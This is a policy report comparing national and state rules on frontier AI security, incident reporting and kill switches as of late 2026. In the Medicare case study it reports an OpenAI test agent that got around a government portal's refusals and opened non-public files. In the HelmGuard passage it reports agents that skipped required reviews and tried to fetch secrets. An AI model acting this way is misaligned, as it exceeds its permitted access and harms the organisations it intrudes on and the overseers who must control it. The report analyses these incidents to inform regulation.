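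New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The first version, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, was tougher and allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million. It also counted the theft or escape of model weights as a safety incident if this clearly raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final text largely adopts California's definitions instead. Companies benefit from having one set of definitions in two large states, but New York gave up the broader duty to report theft.

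In 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass a frontier AI law, SB 315. Its main addition is to require independent audits, starting in 2028. California's SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and the EU's Code makes independent security reviews the exception. Illinois may therefore be the first of these governments to produce regular outside evidence about American developers. The audits will reveal more about security if auditors can inspect the systems that hold the model weights than if they can only check whether the company followed its published plan.

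### The contest over federal override

Technology companies want one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads the industry group CCIA, argues that conflicting state requirements are costly, especially for small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker for frontier security than for AI rules in general, because the state laws place their main duties on a handful of very large companies, and California and New York have nearly the same thresholds.

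The administration first tried to block state AI laws without replacing them, but none of its measures is a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

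They may still discourage states from passing new laws. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

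In Congress, the question has become how much a federal law should displace. The main proposals differ most on this point.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) and others | Blocks state laws on developing AI models for three years | Discussion draft, which led to the FRONTIER Act |
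| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | Blocks new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Introduced in the House |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Trahan | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Summary published, without full text |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Outline published |

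The Great American AI Act would have turned state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones. Large developers would have had to write and follow risk plans and report critical incidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The draft would also have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

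The three-year block on state laws drew the most criticism. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because of the block. The draft would have added federal duties while removing state ones, so its net effect on security depended on how demanding the federal duties were. If they proved weak, the block would have kept states from responding.

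The FRONTIER Act narrowed the block on state laws to three subjects, but these are the core of the state frontier laws. SB 53's clause on protecting weights is part of a transparency duty, so a federal law in this form would probably displace similar clauses in other states. The bill is, however, stricter than the state laws. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The largest developers would have to hire an assessor licensed by the department to judge whether their protections reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This requirement is closer to a minimum standard than anything in SB 53, although the assessor would have to decide what counts as acceptable.

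On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The sponsors are still asking experts to comment on the text. The sponsor of another proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier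 AI*, is unclear.

Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which addresses loss of control, in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a shutdown, and companies that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

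Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A theft of model weights would rarely meet that test at the time of the theft.

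The midterm elections in November gave Democrats majorities in both houses, which makes a federal law that preserves stronger state rules more likely than one that overrides state rules entirely. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for frontier safety rules but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

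### Finding an American counterpart

A foreign government that wants to coordinate security rules with the United States has no single agency to approach, because the authority and information it would need are divided among different bodies.

| What the foreign government wants | Whom it would approach | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To know which models have advanced cyber capabilities | NSA | The criteria are classified |
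| Warning of software flaws found with AI | The Treasury's new vulnerability clearinghouse | It handles flaws in software, not the security of AI developers |
| Technical standards and model tests | NIST and CAISI | They cannot order a developer to improve its security |
| News of incidents at American developers | Super Intelligence Force | It is still working out how companies should report |
| Legally required incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's Department of Financial Services from 2027 | They are state agencies without a mandate for foreign policy |

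CAISI looks like the natural partner for other countries' AI security institutes, but its position has been weak. Hyperdimensional reported in June that much of CAISI's staff had been under a stop-work order and could not communicate with other agencies. Senior officials had also dismissed its new head within days of his appointment. The bills that would send incident reports to the Commerce Department would give foreign governments a more durable contact there.

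For now, the most senior contact is Clayton, who is both AI czar and intelligence chief. This probably suits the Five Eyes, whose agencies already exchange secrets with his. It suits the EU's AI Office less well because, as a market regulator, the office may need evidence it can cite openly when it fines a company. Japan and South Korea are close American allies but outside the Five Eyes, so their access would depend more on separate arrangements.

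State laws, by contrast, are public, so a foreign ministry can read or copy them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, found four measures that recur in American state bills and in rules abroad, including a published safety framework. However, the US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for binding agreements with foreign powers. California can sign a non-binding memorandum with another country, but it cannot promise that the federal government will share what it knows about a theft. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but it sets up no channel for sending them to foreign governments.

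A federal law of the kind Democrats favour would give other countries one counterpart for the national minimum, but developers might still face stricter rules in California, New York or Illinois. A federal law that fully overrode state rules would be simpler for an ally to deal with, but it would remove any state protections that went further than the federal ones. An ally mainly concerned with preventing model theft may prefer strong rules from several American authorities to a weak rule from one.

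## Requirements in Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea

Of these five countries, only South Korea has a binding AI statute with duties specific to the most capable models. Britain has an internationally respected testing body but no frontier AI law. A bill before its Parliament would give ministers powers to gather information about incidents caused by AI agents. Canada, Australia and Japan rely mostly on guidance and on cybersecurity laws written for other industries.

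### Testing by consent in Britain

Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, but only when a developer agrees. The limits of this arrangement are a main theme of *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Because AISI is not a regulator, a developer can refuse to hand over a new model, leave an incident unreported, or release a model that AISI considers too risky.

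AISI's access to American models before release may depend on the US government's agreement as well as the developers'. In October 2026, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced* reported that AISI had "once again" received access to major American models before release, which implies that it had lost that access for a time. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the new evaluations followed work with leading developers and the US government.

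Later that month the government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for staff and computing power, but it gives AISI no right to see a model. AISI also cannot learn much about how well a developer guards a model's weights by testing what the model can do. Britain's code of practice for AI cybersecurity covers protection, but it is voluntary.

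### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025. The bill amends 2018 regulations that require providers of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and health care, to secure their computer systems, according to the official page *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Twelve regulators enforce the existing rules, each in its own sector. The government's *Summary of the Bill* says the rules cover physical threats as well as hacking, so a break-in or a power cut counts as a risk.

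The Bill extends these rules to four groups:

- data centres with a computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself;
- large and medium managed service providers, which run or protect other organisations' computer systems;
- companies that control at least 300 megawatts of electricity flowing to smart appliances, such as car chargers;
- critical suppliers, which regulators can designate one by one.

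The British government told the House of Lords in July 2026 that managed service providers need regulation because they have deep access to their customers' systems, according to a copy of the debate on Westminster Brief. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that organisations covered by the Bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face tougher penalties.

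Frontier developers are not one of the four groups, but a developer could still fall under the Bill because of its infrastructure or its customers. A developer that ran its own large data centre in Britain would have to secure it under the supervision of Ofcom, the communications regulator. This would also apply to an American company. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the data-centre duties cover operators established abroad if they deliver the service in Britain.

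An AI company could also be regulated under the fourth group, critical suppliers. The government's examples are companies that provide diagnostics to the health service or chemicals to water companies, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The test is whether disruption would significantly affect the economy or the everyday functioning of society. If hospitals came to depend on one company's AI model, a regulator might designate that company too.

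Neither route creates a rule about model weights. The Bill is designed to keep essential services running, and a spy could copy a model without disrupting them. Good general security at a data centre would protect the weights stored there, but the developer may keep other copies in the United States, where Ofcom has no authority.

### The clause on AI agents

The 2025 version of the Bill set no standards for the use of AI, which some critics considered a missed opportunity. The government's position changed after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of summer 2026. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the government would explore strengthening the Bill to deal with loss of control and look at how organisations could report near misses.

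Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI policy research group, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that any reporting duty might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services, and not to the companies whose models caused the harm.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. It is meant to help the government understand how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Lords added the clause to the Bill, and MPs then debated it.

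The clause, as Miller describes it in *Cyber security*, lets the government gather information only when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. It would presumably apply if a developer's agent broke out of a test and hacked a British hospital, but it would not apply if a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights by ordinary hacking, because no agent would have escaped control.

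The clause also seems not to cover attacks in which people deliberately use AI, because the agent is then doing what its user wants. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. It described human attackers who connect AI models to conventional hacking tools, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears as Andy Burnham Calls* (2026). The attack that disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions that month may have been another such case. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government has not disclosed who was responsible.

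What the clause would cover in practice is also unclear. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example during the Commons debate, he said he might have to write to her. Miller argues that a company cannot lose oversight it never had, so the clause might not apply to one that never monitored its agents. The word "control" weakens this objection, because an agent can exceed its instructions whether or not anyone is watching. But a company that keeps no record of what its agents did will have little to tell the government.

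Miller also complains that the clause doesn't cover near misses, which companies would report voluntarily, if at all. His firm, HelmGuard, found that its AI agents had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and, in one case, tried to fetch secrets from live systems. The firm's defences stopped that attempt, so there was no incident. HelmGuard sells security, which gives Miller a commercial reason to want more monitoring. Even so, his example shows that the government's October promise to look at near misses matters, because an agent that fails to break into one system may succeed with the next.

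### Whether the clause binds foreign developers

Smith and Miller disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. Miller describes a much narrower power to collect information after an incident. The two accounts partly overlap, since a minister could send questions to a company in California without having a say in how it secures its models.

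The narrower reading fits better with what MPs wrote afterwards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, published a month after the government tabled the clause, still described most developers of the most advanced models as beyond Britain's jurisdiction. It also still listed access to models and mandatory incident reporting as gaps. This is not conclusive, because the clause was not yet law and the committee was describing Britain's existing powers.

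Ministers will write secondary legislation, the detailed rules under the Bill, after consulting industry. These rules could determine which companies must respond and how much information they must provide. A separate provision limits which foreign partners can receive information.

For now, a foreign developer might have to answer questions after an incident that affects Britain. Neither Smith nor Miller describes a duty to protect model weights or meet any security level. Enforcement would also be hard against a company with no staff or property in the country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London, which gives Britain more leverage over them than over a Chinese developer whose model British companies download.

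### Proposals for stronger powers

Members of both houses have tried to go further. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to give AISI statutory powers, citing the Hugging Face attack among his reasons. With such powers, AISI would no longer depend entirely on developers' goodwill. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding new sectors as threats emerged. He argued that the Bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors and leaves out too much of the economy. The government has so far rejected a single regulator.

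Other proposals concern emergencies. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers obtain last-resort powers over data centres and AI models. It would also require official reports on AI emergencies to consider systems that can escape human oversight. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords. The government resisted it, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

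The government has a point about the technology, because an order to shut down a British data centre would stop only the copies of a model that run there. The developer could keep serving customers from abroad, and the order would not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere. The power would be more useful if an AI agent had taken over computers in Britain and was using them to attack others. In that case, a regulator that already knew who operated each large data centre could act faster, and the Bill would give Ofcom that role.

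The Bill had not become law by 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Burnham appeared before the Commons Liaison Committee. His government still only planned to pass it, so developers had no duties under the AI clause at that point.

### The ten gaps found by MPs

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026. It found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

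1. no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable;
2. no legal power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use before release;
5. no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
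8. insufficient safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. inadequate rules on liability and redress;
10. insufficient protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth gap is the closest to a security requirement. The summer's attacks began inside companies' own tests, so rules that applied only once a model was on sale would have come too late to prevent them. None of the ten headings mentions the theft of model weights, although rules on containment or on checking developers' claims could cover it. A law that closed the gaps as the committee lists them might do more to contain models than to prevent their theft.

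The eighth gap concerns openly released weights. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release their models this way and that the low cost is likely to speed up adoption. A British rule on releases would bind only the companies Britain can regulate, and British businesses could still download models from others.

The committee does not think one law is enough, so it asks the government for a strategy that combines five approaches: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would probably matter most to frontier developers. A company that guarded its model weights poorly might be in breach even if no regulation listed the measures it should have taken. But the duty could be as vague as the EU's requirement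 of "adequate" cybersecurity.

By convention, the government has two months to reply to a select committee, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027. Burnham's evidence on 30 November gives some idea of the government's direction. He called for developers to report incidents quickly and for independent experts to check how they manage risks, which overlaps with the sixth and third gaps. But he presented these as aims for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wants to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. At home, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

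Some people in the industry want Britain to act alone. Stuart Harvey, who heads the data company Datactics, told ITPro that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The EU reaches foreign developers this way, but Britain has a much smaller market.

### Canada

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in 2022, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. In late 2023 the government proposed extending it to general-purpose models. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament, ending the session.

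Canada still has a voluntary code from September 2023. Companies that sign it promise, among other things, to assess cybersecurity risks to their advanced generative models and take proportionate measures against them, including against poisoned training data. Cohere, Canada's main developer of large models, has signed it. In November 2024 Canada also set up an AI safety institute, which does research and has no power over companies.

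The binding requirements on a developer come from general law. Canada's federal privacy act requires companies to protect personal information and to report breaches that create a real risk of significant harm. A company would have to report the theft of customers' conversations, but probably not the theft of model weights alone. Bill C-8, which the government introduced in June 2025, concerns the cybersecurity of vital services such as banking, telecommunications, energy and transport, and does not list AI development among them.

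### Australia

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI and asked whether they should also apply to general-purpose models. It dropped the proposal in December 2025, when it said in its National AI Plan that it would rely on existing laws and regulators. A week earlier it had announced an AI safety institute to test models and advise those regulators. The government's guidance for companies on adopting AI is voluntary.

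Australia's cybersecurity law is stricter than its AI policy. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects their services, and within 72 hours if the effect is smaller. The Act covers some companies that store or process important data for government or other critical operators, so it might apply to a frontier developer's cloud provider even if it didn't apply to the developer.

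A second law, the Cyber Security Act of 2024, applies more widely. Most businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million must tell the government within 72 hours if they pay a ransom after a cyberattack. A developer doing business in Australia could have to report paying criminals who threatened to publish its model weights. If it refused to pay, it would not have to report under this Act, even though the criminals still had the weights.

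A loss of control over an AI model has already affected Australia. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, as The Straits Times reported. Under Australian infrastructure law, the organisation under attack must report the incident, but the model's developer has no matching duty.

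### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act is mainly meant to promote the technology. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It directs companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give advice. It has no threshold for advanced models, no security standard and no penalties.

The Japanese government's more specific advice is in its AI Guidelines for Business, first published in 2024, which ask developers to keep their systems secure but are not legally binding. Japan's AI safety institute, founded the same year, writes guides to testing but cannot compel developers to take part.

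Japan has also put its binding duties into cybersecurity law. In May 2025 Parliament passed legislation on "active cyber defence", which the government planned to bring fully into force by 2027. The law allows the authorities to disable servers that attackers are using, and it requires operators of essential infrastructure, in sectors such as electricity, finance and telecommunications, to report intrusions. AI development is not one of these sectors, so the theft of a model from a Japanese developer would not by itself have to be reported under this law.

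### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects South Korea's market or users, so it can bind an American developer. It exempts AI that serves only national defence or security. The main duties for frontier developers depend on thresholds in the government's implementing decree.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; maintain a process to monitor and respond to safety incidents; send the results to the science ministry | Companies responsible for AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, if the system also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights |
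| Appoint a representative in South Korea | Foreign companies without a Korean office that had annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services, or an average of 1 million daily users in South Korea |

The computing threshold of 10^26 operations equals California's, but the decree adds two conditions, so a developer can pass the threshold and still argue that the duties do not apply. The thresholds for having to appoint a representative are much easier to meet. A large American company could have to appoint one in Seoul even if none of its models reached the computing threshold.

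The Act has no separate cybersecurity duty like the one in the EU's Article 55. A developer's duty to manage risks "throughout the system's life" could reasonably cover theft and tampering, and an escaped agent would clearly be a safety incident. But the Act does not list protections for model weights or set a deadline for reporting their theft. South Korea's network law partly fills that gap by requiring providers of online services, whether or not they work on AI, to report a breach within 24 hours of learning of it.

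If the science ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials to a company's premises and order the company to stop or correct the conduct. Companies that defy such an order, or fail to appoint a representative, face a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the law relies mainly on the ministry's orders and on the developer's wish to keep doing business in South Korea.

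### Where the duties come from

All five countries base their requirements on general cybersecurity law, voluntary testing and AI statutes. The table shows Britain's requirements at the end of November 2026 and the other four countries' at the start of that year.

| Country | General cybersecurity law | Testing body | AI statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2018 regulations for essential services, with the Bill pending | AISI, by consent | None |
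| Canada | Privacy act; Bill C-8 proposed for vital services | Safety institute, by consent | None |
| Australia | Incident reports from critical infrastructure; reports of ransom payments | Safety institute, being set up | None |
| Japan | 2025 law for essential infrastructure, being phased in | Safety institute, by consent | Yes, without penalties |
| South Korea | 24-hour breach reports from online services | Safety institute, by consent | Yes, with duties above 10^26 operations and small fines |

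Britain relies most on testing, and Australia on infrastructure law. Canada has the fewest binding requirements for developers. Of the five countries, only South Korea regulates companies because of the models they build. General cybersecurity law usually requires the organisation that was attacked to report the attack. If the attacker was an AI agent, that organisation may not know whose model it was. The developer could find out, but often has no duty to tell anyone.

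## How the national rules compare when an incident crosses borders

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI knew of the breach by mid-August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The case is a good test of the national rules because the developer and the victim were in different countries. It is also unusually well documented, since the Australian government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

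### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the portal refused some requests, the agent got around the refusals and opened non-public files.

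This happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The released documents show what followed:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of past test and training runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
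- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September, the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach.

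The longest delay was the roughly eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. A reporting deadline could not have shortened that delay, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed, but it could have shortened the four weeks that followed. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying it spent those four weeks "validating and investigating the facts".

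OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. But the agency had not detected the intrusion on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

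### What the Australian inquiries have found

The government ordered a "rapid review", and a parliamentary committee on AI also questioned the companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reported that on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish its findings. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese had said investigators would examine why government systems missed the breach. Their answer is still not public. Services Australia also took part in the review, so it helped judge its own performance.

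In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contacts with three other government sites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites. The failed attempt on the statistics agency also suggests that Marles's first description was too mild.

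ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether anyone broke Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. The HeadTopics article also reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not show that no crime took place.

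### Who had to report the breach

In the summer of 2026, no rule clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia that the company's agents had broken into a government website. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*.

The EU came closest to requiring a report, though not to Australia. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. If OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August, its report to the AI Office was due by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But OpenAI could argue that a low-impact incident was not "serious".

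The AI Act is binding but might not apply. The Commission claims the power to act when a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, and an intrusion into an Australian portal had no obvious effect on that market. If the Act did apply, the Commission could have fined OpenAI for failing to report, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

California's SB 53 was also in force, and its thresholds almost certainly cover OpenAI. But the breach falls outside the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and there are no reports that the agent deceived OpenAI in getting past the portal's defences. If it had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

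New York's RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027. Its definitions largely follow California's, so it would probably not have covered the breach either. Its 72-hour deadline is shorter than the EU's five days, but it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that spent four weeks validating the facts could argue that the 72 hours had not yet started. The EU's Code requires a report once there is reasonable suspicion of an incident, so the EU could receive a report earlier despite its longer deadline.

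In June, the US government did not require AI developers to report incidents. On 9 October, its Super Intelligence Force demanded that they report incidents immediately and help the organisations affected. If that includes foreign organisations, the same demand in June would have called for OpenAI to help Services Australia directly, though the demand has no clear legal force.

Australia's infrastructure law requires the organisation under attack to report the incident. If the law applies to a statistics portal, its deadlines would have started only when Services Australia learned of the breach in September.

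Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea had no rule that required OpenAI to report an attack on an Australian website. Their rules would have been weak even if the website had been their own, because none of them set a deadline for a developer to report an intrusion by its own agent. Britain's pending clause on AI agents would help ministers only if they already knew there was an incident to ask about.

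A report to one government also does not ensure that the affected government learns of the incident. SB 53 sets up no channel to foreign governments. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement, but does not require the Commission to warn them. The AI Office could therefore have known about the breach in August while the Australian government did not.

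Whom a company notifies matters as well as the deadline. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company emailed the public inbox, according to HeadTopics. Australia's AI Safety Institute was not told for nine more days because nobody at Services Australia had passed the email on. Albanese said national standards due by the end of 2026 would specify how companies must notify the government.

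### What Australia's planned law would change

The breach led Australia to reverse its policy of relying on existing laws and regulators. The government now intends to introduce an AI bill in 2027 and create a regulator that can impose penalties. The planned standards would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia.

Companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. This would include an agent breaking into a website without hurting anyone, which California's definitions do not cover. The government has not set a deadline for reporting, and the recommendation is only that ministers "consider" making reporting mandatory. According to Bot Mutiny, Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

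The other planned duties include security controls at every stage of development and deployment, independent evaluation of models, and published safety and security frameworks. The review also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. Such protection could encourage early reports, but the government would have to limit it so that prompt reporting did not excuse poor security.

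### If someone stole an unreleased model

Suppose instead that a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model from an American data centre, and the developer discovered the theft before anyone used the copy.

The EU's Code would give a signatory five days to report the theft to the AI Office, although the Act itself might not require a report. California would require one only if the theft led to death or injury, and New York would probably do the same. The US task force might expect a report.

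The existing rules in Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan would probably not require a report of the theft itself, and Britain's pending clause would not apply either. South Korea's 24-hour rule for breaches of online services might apply if the thief got in through such a service, but it would be hard to enforce over an American server.

Australia's planned duty to maintain security controls throughout development would cover an unreleased model. Whether the company also had to tell Australia about a theft in Texas would depend on how the law defined an incident.

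Rules triggered by local harm work particularly badly when model weights are stolen. The developer may be the only organisation other than the thief's that knows about the theft, whereas after the Medicare breach an Australian agency at least had its own records to search. At that point no foreign government has been attacked, but any of them could be attacked with the stolen model.

### The regimes side by side

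The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. Outside the EU, California, New York and South Korea, most duties are voluntary or fall on someone other than the developer.

| Regime | Coverage | Required protection | Outside verification | Reporting deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Systemic-risk models on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 operations | "Adequate" cybersecurity; the voluntary Code lists measures | Security review only if in-house expertise is inadequate, under the Code | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
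| US federal government | All AI developers, under the October demand | No general minimum | Outside auditor for six companies, under the voluntary accord | "Immediately", with no statute cited | None specified |
| California | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | The developer's own published practices | Developer describes any use of outside assessors | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
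| New York, from January 2027 | Same main thresholds as California | The developer's own published framework | None required | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Britain | No AI statute; Bill pending | Voluntary code | AISI tests models by consent | None for developers | None for developers |
| Canada | Signatories of a voluntary code | Proportionate measures, by promise | Safety institute, by consent | None for model incidents | None for model security |
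| Australia | Infrastructure operators; developers under a planned law | None specific to developers yet | Independent evaluation planned | 12 or 72 hours for infrastructure operators; none set for developers | "Significant" penalties planned |
| Japan | Companies in general, through a duty to cooperate | Non-binding guidelines | Safety institute, by consent | None for developers | None |
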